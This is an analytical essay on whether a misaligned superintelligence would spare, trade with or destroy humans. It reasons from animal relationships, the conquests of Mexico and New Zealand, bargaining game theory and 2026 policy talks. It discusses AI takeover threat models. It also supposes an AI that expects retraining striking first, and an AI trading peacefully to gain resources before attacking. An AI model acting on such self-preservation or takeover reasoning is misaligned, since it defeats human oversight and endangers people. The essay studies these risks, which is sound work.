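The first is mutual benefit. People look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops, and gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The second is avoidance, as when a swimmer moves away from a jellyfish because that is easier than destroying it. Biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to explain why rivals often avoid damaging fights. The third is indifference, which is how people treat most plankton. Brennan-Marquez expects these arrangements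 between humans and AI as well, since they are far more common in nature than extermination.

The emu fence fits this account very well. It kept the birds off the wheat with less trouble than killing them all, and the department that managed emus reached a similar conclusion about the south-west. Rats in cities fit too, since residents mostly seal their bins and put up with the rats that remain. Harmful bacteria fit less well, because patients and doctors can't avoid an infection that has already started. Smallpox and the screwworm don't fit at all, because people judged them harmful enough to eliminate and found a method that worked.

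Indifference is the weakest part of the proposal. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be very destructive, citing rainforest species that people have harmed without thinking about them, much as miners in eastern Congo harm gorillas. Most human projects don't threaten plankton because few need the open sea, but people use land and electricity that an AI might want for its computers.

Counting species also makes the odds look better than they are. Most species are small or live in the sea, so a tally of human relationships with other species will include many more cases like plankton than like gorillas. Primates are a better guide than plankton to how a large, slow-breeding land animal fares beside a much more capable one. Humans are primates, and Estrada and colleagues (2017) found that about 60% of primate species were threatened with extinction, mainly because of farming, logging,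 mining and hunting.

Brennan-Marquez argues that AI's greater ability is no reason in principle to expect more destruction, because it makes a rival easier to destroy but also easier to avoid or cooperate with. This is a good objection to the assumption that an AI able to destroy humanity would do so. But the share of rivals destroyed could still change, because a new method can make one option easier by much more than the others. Releasing sterile flies, for example, made it much easier to eradicate the screwworm, which ranchers had previously had to live with.

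The same thing may soon happen to the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread even if it harms the animals that inherit it. Kyrou and colleagues (2018) put one that makes females sterile into caged malaria mosquitoes, and the populations died out within 7 to 11 generations. Nobody has yet released such a mosquito in the wild, where resistance could still evolve. If the method works there, the difficulty of removing these mosquitoes will no longer protect them, and they will survive only if people choose to keep them.

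## Ants: why people do not trade with them

Ants come into the debate about AI in two ways. The older use is to illustrate indifference. A construction crew building a car park will pour concrete over an ants' nest without thinking about the ants. A superintelligence might likewise destroy people because it wanted their land for something else. As with the miners in eastern Congo, no malice is involved. But the example starts from the assumption that the builders don't care about ants, so it isn't evidence about whether an AI would care about people.

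The other use is as a reply to the argument that a powerful AI would leave people alive because it could gain by trading with them. The reply is that people don't trade with ants. Whether it is right matters a lot because, if trade could protect people, they would be fairly safe even from an AI that didn't care about them, as long as it found them useful.

### What ants could do for people

Grace (2023) takes the retort literally and asks why people don't trade with ants. The usual explanation, as she reconstructs it, is that ants own nothing people want, and that if they did, people could just take it. She thinks this is broadly wrong because it treats trade as a swap of objects. Much of what people buy from one another is work, which they couldn't get from an ant by killing it.

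Ants could do many jobs for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carrying glue to cracks, looking for rot under houses, and digging tunnels for flexible pipes so that nobody has to dig up the garden. Some ants already manage other species. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus on cut leaves and stop collecting a kind of leaf if it poisons the fungus. Other ants guard aphids and take them along when the colony moves.

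Grace also estimates the cost of this work. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost about $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises the pay to $5, since the ants might want more than bare subsistence to give up foraging. She bases their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a bread roll, which is about 50 grams. A colony could therefore clean the floor for around $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

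At that rate, $5 buys less than nine minutes of human cleaning, so the ants would probably be cheaper. The estimate is rough because the food bill is for a million ants and the carcass figure is for a colony of unstated size. The ants would also eat 40 times the weight of the crumbs they removed, though this hardly matters while sugar is cheap. Competition from machines is a more serious problem. A $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasted three years would cost about 27 cents a day, plus a little electricity. Ants would do better at jobs such as cleaning pipes, where both people and machines struggle.

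### Communication as the obstacle

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. Nobody can tell a colony what to do or make it understand that payment will follow. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory and stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago.

But a very simple trade would need little of this. Suppose a family could tell the ants in its kitchen that they would find a plate of honey in the garden if they all left at once, and that they would die if they stayed. The family would save the trouble of killing them, and the ants would survive and get a meal. Similarly, a crew at the building site that could tell ants to move by Thursday could spare them with little effort, and might do so even if it cared only very slightly about them.

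AI systems can already talk to people, so they would not face the communication barrier that hinders trade between people and ants. Grace argues that people could still make deals with a superintelligence that had some thoughts no human could follow, because a useful deal rarely requires the cleverer side's most difficult ideas. An offer to leave someone alone if they move elsewhere, for example, is easy to understand.

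Communication can't be the whole explanation, though, because people have gained from ants without it. Grace notes that farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Chinese citrus growers put the nests of predatory ants in their trees, and the ants ate other insects, as they would have done anyway. If the ants had been able to communicate, they could have done jobs that were less instinctive and asked for better terms, but the growers could get the pest control they wanted without any agreement.

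### Capuchins that pay with tokens

Other animals can trade with people, and they help show how much a trade requires. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* that "nobody ever saw a dog make a fair and deliberate exchange" of bones with another dog. *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases* (Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos, 2006) quotes this passage, then describes how six tufted capuchins, South American monkeys that had never traded before, learned to buy food from people. The New York Times' *Monkey Business* reports that it took several months of repetition to teach them that a small metal disc would buy a treat, and would still buy one the next day.

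In each session a monkey had 12 discs to spend. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides of its chamber, each with food in one hand and the other hand empty. The monkey put a disc in one of the empty hands and received that person's food. Once three of the monkeys had settled into a steady pattern of buying apple and either grapes or gelatin, the experimenters halved the price of apple by giving two pieces for a disc. They also cut each monkey's budget to nine or ten discs, so it could still afford roughly what it had bought before. Two monkeys responded much as human shoppers would. One raised the share of its discs spent on apple from 47% to 69%, and the other from 42% to 64%. The third kept spending about half its discs on apple, possibly because it wasn't paying attention to prices.

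The capuchins also kept track of how sellers behaved. In a later experiment, one person showed a monkey one piece of apple and handed it over. Another showed two pieces but always took one away before handing over the other. Both sold one piece for one disc, but five monkeys chose the first seller in 79% of trades. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a dislike of losses, which people share. The result also matters for trade, because an animal that couldn't tell an offer from a delivery would be very easy to cheat.

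An animal can therefore take part in an exchange without language if it can connect an object with a reward and give up the object before receiving the reward. Its understanding may still be limited. *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* describes tests on five capuchins in Rome and concludes that they treated tokens as symbols, though not as money in the human sense. *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward* mentions experiments in which monkeys using tokens failed to plan ahead, which would rule out any deal with a long delay.

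The capuchins also had nothing to sell. The discs belonged to the researchers, who handed them out at the start of each session and got them back by the end. The researchers gained data. The capuchins could communicate well enough to trade, but they depended entirely on people curious enough to set up a market for them.

### Macaques that return stolen goods

The long-tailed macaques around Uluwatu Temple in Bali do have things that people want, because they steal them. They snatch glasses, phones and sandals from visitors and return them in exchange for food, usually from the temple staff. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk* puts the population at about 400, in five groups.

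Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, filmed the macaques on 273 days and found that older animals did better:

| Age group | Attempted thefts that succeeded | Attempted exchanges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles | 39% | 72% |
| Subadults | 62% | 89% |
| Adults | 69% | 92% |

Adults' greater strength helps them pull a sandal off someone's foot, but it can't explain what they choose to steal. People tried to bargain for 8% of stolen empty containers, compared with 99% of electronic devices and wallets. When the researchers put two objects on a tray, one of them a phone or a pair of glasses and the other a hat or a shoe, adults took the phone or glasses 70 times out of 80. Juveniles did so 45 times, which is close to chance. Adults and subadults also held out for more food when they had something valuable.

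People could often take their property back from macaques by force, but they seldom do. *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (Peterson, Fuentes and Wandia, 2022) reports 92 successful thefts by 13 young males in 197 hours of observation. The macaque exchanged the object for food in 44 cases and gave it up for nothing in 31. People took it back by force in five. In the rest, the macaque dropped the object or the observation ended first. Offering a piece of fruit is safer than grabbing for a phone, because the macaque may bite and the phone may fall off the cliff where the temple stands.

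The macaques give the stronger side a reason to bargain instead of taking what it wants, a condition the capuchin experiments didn't test. But this is closer to ransom than to the trade Grace has in mind. A visitor who ransoms a stolen phone is better off than one who loses it, but worse off than one who never met a macaque. Ransom gives the stronger side a reason to get rid of the weaker one, or at least to keep its belongings out of reach. People can make more elaborate threats and agreements than macaques can, but a threat alone doesn't make people useful to the stronger side.

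### Why being able to talk may not be enough

Some critics of Grace's essay think she overstates the importance of communication. They argue that even with a perfect translator, a colony might be unable to plan a route through a building's pipes or remember on Friday what it had agreed on Monday. This is probably true of ants, but it's a weak objection to trade between people and AI. Many of the jobs on her list would require only about a trained dog's level of understanding, and people can understand contracts, deadlines and penalties.

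People could still have trouble committing to a deal, because eight billion of them can't make a promise as one party. If an AI offered to leave people unharmed in exchange for their leaving some region, most might go, but others would take the offer as an insult and fight. Even 1% would be 80 million people. An AI that expected this might decide the offer wasn't worth making.

Language also makes it easier to force someone to work. People can't force ants to do most of the work they're capable of, partly because ants don't understand orders or threats. Slave owners used orders and threats to make the people they enslaved work for little more than food and shelter. An AI with overwhelming force might do the same to humans. People would then survive as long as they were useful, but with no control over their lives and probably very little wellbeing.

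The most serious objection is that the stronger party can replace the weaker one or redesign it. Self-interest gives an AI a reason to hire people only if it has no cheaper way to get the same work done. People have long treated animals this way. About 4,500 years ago, people in Syria and Mesopotamia crossed donkeys with Syrian wild asses to get a strong animal for pulling wagons. They stopped once they had domestic horses, which were easier to breed. People then had no use for the wild ass except as game, and it died out in the 1920s. Better communication with wild asses would hardly have made them more useful than horses.

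I think this objection succeeds against the hope that trade would protect people indefinitely. A superintelligence with good robots could presumably do almost any human job using less energy and land than a person needs. Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. An AI might value some things because people made them, as buyers will pay extra for a handwoven shawl. But people's safety would then depend on the AI having that particular taste, whereas trade was appealing because it seemed to protect people whatever the AI cared about.

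### How long people would stay useful

Grace concedes much of this. Ants can do many things that people can't, but AI may eventually be better than people at everything people can do. People would then have less to offer AI than ants could offer people if ants could talk. She wonders whether AI would want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to communicate with ants.

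She still disagrees with the retort, mostly about timing. An AI could become very powerful well before it could do everything people do, and people might still be useful for some specialised tasks in the meantime. At present, AI depends on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. A misaligned AI that took control while it still needed this work would have a selfish reason to keep the workers alive, but only until it had built machines to replace them. It would have no such reason to protect everyone else.

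Grace also points out that someone with no useful skills can still offer to get out of the way. This is the same kind of deal as the one with the honey, and it could save lives if an AI wanted a particular piece of land and would rather not fight for it. But the offer is worth no more to the AI than the trouble of removing people by force, which might not be much. People would also need somewhere to go. Ants that leave a kitchen can still live in the garden, but people would need land, water and sunlight that the AI was willing to do without.

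## Conquered peoples: what planning, bargaining and coordination do for the weaker side

Anyone who argues from the gorilla's helplessness to human helplessness leaves out the abilities that people would rely on most. Gorillas did not foresee the threat from humans, and they can't make treaties, threaten anyone beyond arm's reach or act together in groups larger than a few families. Humans can do all of these things. They began discussing the danger from intelligent machines decades before such machines existed. They can write rules and pay inspectors to enforce them. They could offer a powerful AI more than just getting out of its way, and they could threaten to cut off its electricity or bomb its data centres. They can also cooperate with their enemies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox.

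Comparisons with animals can't test this objection, because no animal can plan, bargain and organise as well as humans can. Conquered peoples had these abilities and were as intelligent as their conquerors, so their defeats show what the abilities can do for a weaker side when its disadvantage comes from something other than intelligence.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec Empire had several million people, and its island capital, Tenochtitlan, had perhaps 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled through him for some months. In mid-1520 the inhabitants rose and drove the Spaniards out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year and besieged the city, which surrendered on 13 August 1521.

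These figures come mostly from Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project and whose 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, uses the conquest as its first case. The second is Francisco Pizarro, who reached the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during an epidemic and a civil war, and captured its emperor at their first meeting. The third is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and seized key ports around the Indian Ocean from opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

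Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home. He thinks they would have lacked the skill in strategy and diplomacy that the Spanish and Portuguese had gained from earlier conquests. An AI might therefore take over without miraculous weapons. He imagines a war in which only one side has AI advisers. That side wins, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

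He warns that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history hadn't changed his overall opinion.

### What historians correct

The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press) that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the attackers during the siege. Most of the rest were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire they were attacking. Restall therefore rejects the idea that a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Kokotajlo's own figures are similar, with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors on Cortés's side at the end.

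The allies also decided for themselves when to fight. In late June 1521 the defenders captured 68 Spaniards, about a tenth of the company, and executed them on the main temple. Tens of thousands of the besiegers then went home. They came back in July, when the defenders were retreating and starving. Restall therefore calls the siege a Mexican tragedy rather than a Spanish military action. HistoryNet reports that he considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who survived a civil war among indigenous peoples. That view gives superior cunning a much smaller role than Kokotajlo's account does.

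Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and finds this approach in most of them. In those books, the main question has shifted from how a few Spaniards beat a huge empire to why so many different groups joined the war and what each of them wanted from it.

Historians don't all give technology the same weight, though. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), Camilla Townsend makes it central to her explanation of the conquest, and includes ships, printing presses and navigation as well as steel and guns. She finds little evidence that the Mexicans ever took the Spaniards for gods. In her view, they noticed the gap in technology at once and responded intelligently. She attributes the gap to the plants available for farming, not to any difference in intelligence. Parts of Eurasia had protein-rich wild plants such as wheat and peas,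 so farming was worthwhile early there, and settled farmers had longer to develop metalworking and the technologies that followed. Mexicans had to spend thousands of years turning a nearly useless grass into maize.

Disease mattered too, though it probably did more to shape what followed the conquest than the conquest itself. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had entered the capital, and Kokotajlo points out that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Epidemics reduced the population of central Mexico by perhaps 80–90% within a century, and the Spaniards' former allies lost most of the warriors who had given the Spaniards reason to respect them.

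Kokotajlo's cases also look less regular once failures are included. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, the port that guarded the Red Sea.

These corrections weaken the claim that a tiny force can overpower a vast one, but they strengthen Kokotajlo's point about advisers, because the Spaniards gained an empire largely by joining a war among other people. An AI in the same position would need some humans who hated or feared their rivals enough to accept its help, but it wouldn't need to defeat humanity.

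### What Tlaxcala got for its help

Tlaxcala, a state east of the Aztec capital, had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Its people fought the Spaniards in September 1519, then allied with them. The archaeologist David Carballo describes the bargain in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021). Tlaxcala supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a refuge when the Spaniards had to flee.

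The Tlaxcalans and the Spanish understood their alliance differently. In Mexico, a victorious state usually collected taxes from the places it defeated and left them to run their own politics and religion. Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. The Tlaxcalans may well have expected to replace one dominant power with another that they could live beside, and for a short time this looked realistic. Restall thinks that when Tenochtitlan fell, Tlaxcala and the city of Tetzcoco were better placed to dominate the region than the thousand or so Spaniards.

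Tlaxcala did keep partial self-government as an "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its leaders worked hard to defend it. They sent a historian to Spain with an illustrated account that depicts the first meeting with Cortés as a gift of turkeys rather than a battle. A document in the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* shows that Tlaxcalans were still reminding the Crown of their services in the eighteenth century. By then they had no army, so they depended on the king's sense of obligation.

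### The Māori in the nineteenth century

The Māori of New Zealand kept more. In 1840 they outnumbered settlers by about 80,000 to 2,000 and had been fighting one another with muskets for more than twenty years. That year over 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, but the Māori text, which nearly all the chiefs signed, gave it something closer to a right to govern and guaranteed the chiefs' authority over their lands and villages.

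Through the 1840s and 1850s, Māori farmers grew much of Auckland's food and shipped wheat and flour as far as Australia. By 1858 settlers slightly outnumbered Māori and wanted more land. Several tribes responded by choosing a king, Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, to hold land together and stop its sale.

War followed in the 1860s. At the war's height, Britain had about 18,000 soldiers and militia in the field, against perhaps 4,000 Māori who had to go home to plant and harvest. Māori engineers built forts with trenches and covered shelters that could survive heavy artillery. At Gate Pā in 1864, about 230 defenders sheltered through a long bombardment and then drove back an assault by a force of some 1,700, killing or wounding over a hundred. The historian James Belich argued in *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict* (1986) that British writers played down such defeats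 because they couldn't accept that Māori had out-thought professional soldiers.

Britain still won most of what it fought for. Seven weeks after Gate Pā, its troops caught Māori in unfinished trenches at Te Ranga and killed more than a hundred. The government confiscated over a million hectares, and a new land court made it easier to buy the rest piece by piece. Māori were also divided, and some tribes fought for the Crown. Māori held about 80% of the North Island in 1860 and about a quarter of it by 1910.

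But the king's followers kept a large district closed to Europeans until the 1880s. From 1867 Māori had four seats in parliament, fewer than their numbers justified. The treaty, which governments had ignored for long periods, became the basis for claims before a tribunal set up in 1975. In 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes for the invasion and paid them NZ$170 million in land and money.

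Organisation was only one reason the Māori did better than many other conquered peoples. New Zealand was expensive to reach, some British officials sincerely wanted to protect Māori, and epidemics there were less destructive than in Mexico. Still, the forts and the King Movement made conquest slower and costlier, and the treaty gave later generations promises they could hold the government to. The treaty helped only because that government had courts and voters who came to care about it, and an AI might have neither.

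Neither conquest required a difference in intelligence, which counts against the assumption behind premise 2 that a large difference in power must come from a large difference in minds. The conclusion about AI is no less worrying, since a lead in a few respects may be enough to dominate.

### Why the cleverer side may back down

A weaker side can sometimes get its way by making a threat it can't withdraw. The Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, shows how. Suppose two equally strong sides want something worth 4, and the loser of a fight suffers damage of 10. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's expected payoff is half of 4 minus half of 10, or −3. The first number in each cell is side A's payoff.

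| | B fights | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **A yields** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

If B is certain to fight, A should yield, because 0 is better than −3. So if B can make itself unable to yield, and A knows this, B gets the whole prize. Being better at reasoning doesn't help A, because yielding is still its best choice. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* compares this with two drivers heading towards each other, where one wins by visibly committing to drive straight on. During the Cold War, some strategists argued on similar grounds for making nuclear retaliation automatic.

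This works only while a fight is bad for the stronger side. With the same prize and damage, A would expect to gain from fighting if its chance of winning were above 71%, whatever B had committed to. An AI confident of victory could ignore the threat. It could also commit first, perhaps more convincingly than people can, by showing its opponents the program it runs on. If both sides commit, they end up in a fight that neither wanted.

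People might do better by threatening to destroy everything an AI hoped to gain from an attack. If they could carry out the threat, attacking wouldn't be worthwhile even if the AI were almost certain to win. Peter Salib, a lawyer, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, mention this possibility in a footnote, citing the Soviet "Dead Hand", a system that could reportedly launch nuclear missiles after the country's leaders had died. But such a system could go off by accident, and a capable AI would have every reason to disable it before doing anything else.

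### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Wars destroy things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to respect a deal once it can demand a better one.

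A small example shows how this can lead to war. Two sides share land that yields 100 a year for two years, and the winner of a war takes whatever yield remains. A war costs each side 10. This year the older power has a 70% chance of winning, but next year its chance will be only 10%.

If the older power fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130, and the rising power can expect 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Peace would give them 200 to share, so both would do better with a split of 140 and 60. But the older power can get at most 100 this year, so it could reach 140 only by receiving 40 next year. By then the rising power could expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a war of its own, so it would give up at most 20. The older power can therefore count on no more than 120 from peace, which is less than the 130 it expects from war, and it attacks. This happens even though neither side is stupid or malicious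 and both know that a better outcome exists.

The conquests show what happens when the older power doesn't attack the newcomer. Spain had reason to treat Tlaxcala well while it needed Tlaxcalan warriors. The British promised the Māori that they could keep their lands when Māori outnumbered settlers 40 to one, then confiscated much of that land a generation later. Some of the people who made these promises probably meant them, but others were in charge by the time the promises had to be kept.

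A misaligned AI that was becoming more capable would be the rising side, and people would have little reason to rely on its promises even if it made them honestly. An AI that expected its developer to replace or retrain it soon would instead be the declining side, and it might act while it still had a chance.

### Legal rights for AI as a way to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. They start from present law, under which companies own their AI systems and can delete them at will. A misaligned AI then has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. In their model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000, and its victim gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000.

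Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI could, for example, develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce small bargains like this one, and each leaves both sides slightly better off. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. A right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough either, since people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it.

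Suppose each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges both have more than 5,000, which is better than a successful attack, and they can keep trading. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a long history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

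The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the fact that people usually value a gain less the later it comes, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That holds only if the discount stays below 0.06% per exchange. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series adds up to 3,000 and never reaches 5,000. Such a low discount may be realistic if exchanges take place every second, but not if a side fears that the other will soon attack or stop needing it.

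Salib and Goldstein accept that trade won't restrain every AI. They argue that legal rights would make little difference to low-power systems, which people can control anyway, or to high-power ones, which could destroy humanity with almost no loss to themselves. They propose these rights for the wide range in between. There, they argue, people could stay useful even to an AI that was better at every task, because its time would be too valuable to spend on all of them.

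An AI could also use its earnings to leave the middle range. It might trade peacefully for years, buy computers, and attack once it no longer needed people. If both sides expected this, Fearon's problem would return, and people would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would give an AI rights only on the condition that it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous, and would also try to increase human abilities. The first measure works only if people can detect what an AI is doing with its money and punish it while they are still able to.

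New Zealand is an uncomfortable precedent for this proposal. Māori had property, a treaty and a profitable trade with Auckland, but the colonial government still invaded the district that grew much of the wheat they sold there. The settlers valued the land more than the trade, and they had become strong enough to take it. But the treaty's guarantees were hard to enforce in the colony's courts, so the case doesn't show that trade fails under the impartial law Salib and Goldstein have in mind.

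### Whether people are coordinating in 2026

By early December 2026, leaders were discussing control of AI much more openly than a year earlier, but they had agreed on very little that anyone could enforce.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only for machines smarter than people. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

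Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned that agreement.

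Two other proposals are broader, but neither has been adopted. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on 23 November for a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

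Gorillas have never done anything like this, and the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September could be useful in a crisis. But none of these measures yet limits how capable an AI anyone may build. The two countries also have a commitment problem. Each might prefer that both slow down, but fears that the other would continue in secret and get ahead. The Aztecs' subjects had a similar problem. Many of them would probably have been better off if nobody had helped the Spaniards, but a city that stayed out while its rivals joined risked being on the losing side.

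### Acting before and bargaining afterwards

The objection from human abilities covers two situations. In the first, nobody has yet built a superintelligence, and people own the computers, write the laws and can decide not to go ahead. They have to trust one another rather than any promise from an AI, and inspection can help because the largest data centres are hard to hide and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Arms-control treaties have worked in roughly this way, with each side counting the other's missiles instead of taking its word.

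Once a misaligned superintelligence exists, planning and bargaining help people only to the extent that they can still offer or destroy things it values. People would have more to bargain with than gorillas do, and this might gain them time or better terms, as it did for the Māori. But what they could offer would probably lose value over time.

The best time for the weaker side to act comes when it is under the least pressure to do so. In 1840 the chiefs could have limited settlement far more easily than the Māori king could in 1863, but few of them had much reason to, since settlers brought tools and trade, and nobody in New Zealand could have known how many would come. Governments in 2026 have more warning than the chiefs had, but AI is already bringing them growth and military advantages that they don't want to give up.

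## Horses: workers who were replaced

Unlike the Māori and Aztecs, who lost their land to people who wanted it, working horses lost their place in the economy without any conflict, because engines came to do the same work more cheaply. Their example shows what can happen to a group that depends on being useful when the stronger side stops needing its work. It can't show how a species loses control over its own future, because horses never had that control.

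For a long time, new machines increased the demand for horses. A railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and within three years the number of daily coaches on the route fell from 29 to one. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

Petrol engines eventually took over nearly every job horses did. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960. The table combines its figures with those in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture.

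| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Almost 26 million | 11% |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 40% |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 88% |
| 1960 | Under 3 million | 97% |

According to Southeast AgNet (2026), farms had about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and 4.69 million in 1954, when tractors outnumbered horses and mules. Early tractors were huge and couldn't work between rows of growing crops, but a model introduced in 1924 could. In the 1930s, rubber tyres made tractors useful for hauling. Tractors took over from horses one job at a time, and in 1940 nearly a fifth of farms still had both horses and tractors.

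Much of the decline in horse numbers came from reduced breeding. Olmstead and Rhode found that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a grown horse relative to the cost of rearing one led breeders to produce about 7–9% fewer foals for the size of the herd. By 1931 they were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals a year needed to keep numbers steady. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. Csorba found that meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940, though the figure reached 49% in 1956, mostly for dog and cat food.

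The shift from horses to tractors was well under way before it was obvious on farms. In 1925, 84% of American farms had horses or mules and only 7% had tractors, but horses already made up less than a third of farmers' investment in new pulling power.

### When work no longer pays for food

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, thought computers might replace workers as tractors had replaced horses. In 1982 he wrote that human labour had always been the main factor of production but might not remain so (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). His chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), gives a fuller argument. Steam engines replaced muscles, but people still had to guide the machines, which made their labour more valuable. Computers could take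 over the guiding too. Leontief accepted that lower wages could delay this, as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But he thought the delay would be temporary, because machines keep improving and there is a limit to how little a horse or a worker can live on.

The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He writes that there was always a wage low enough to keep all of them in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

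This is slightly too simple, because tractors also made feed cheaper. The price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930. But a horse's earnings also had to cover a stable and somebody's time every day, whether or not there was work for it. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 760 million hours a year in looking after animals.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

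Many economists reply to Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An invented farm shows how it works:

| | Acres ploughed in a day | Loads hauled in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 10 | 40 |
| Horse | 1 | 2 |

The tractor is better at both jobs and ploughs ten times as fast as the horse, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. In the time each takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul four loads, while the horse could haul only two. Suppose the farmer has to plough five acres a day. The tractor can do this alone in half a day and haul 20 loads in the other half. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor has time to haul 24 loads, four more than if it did all the ploughing.

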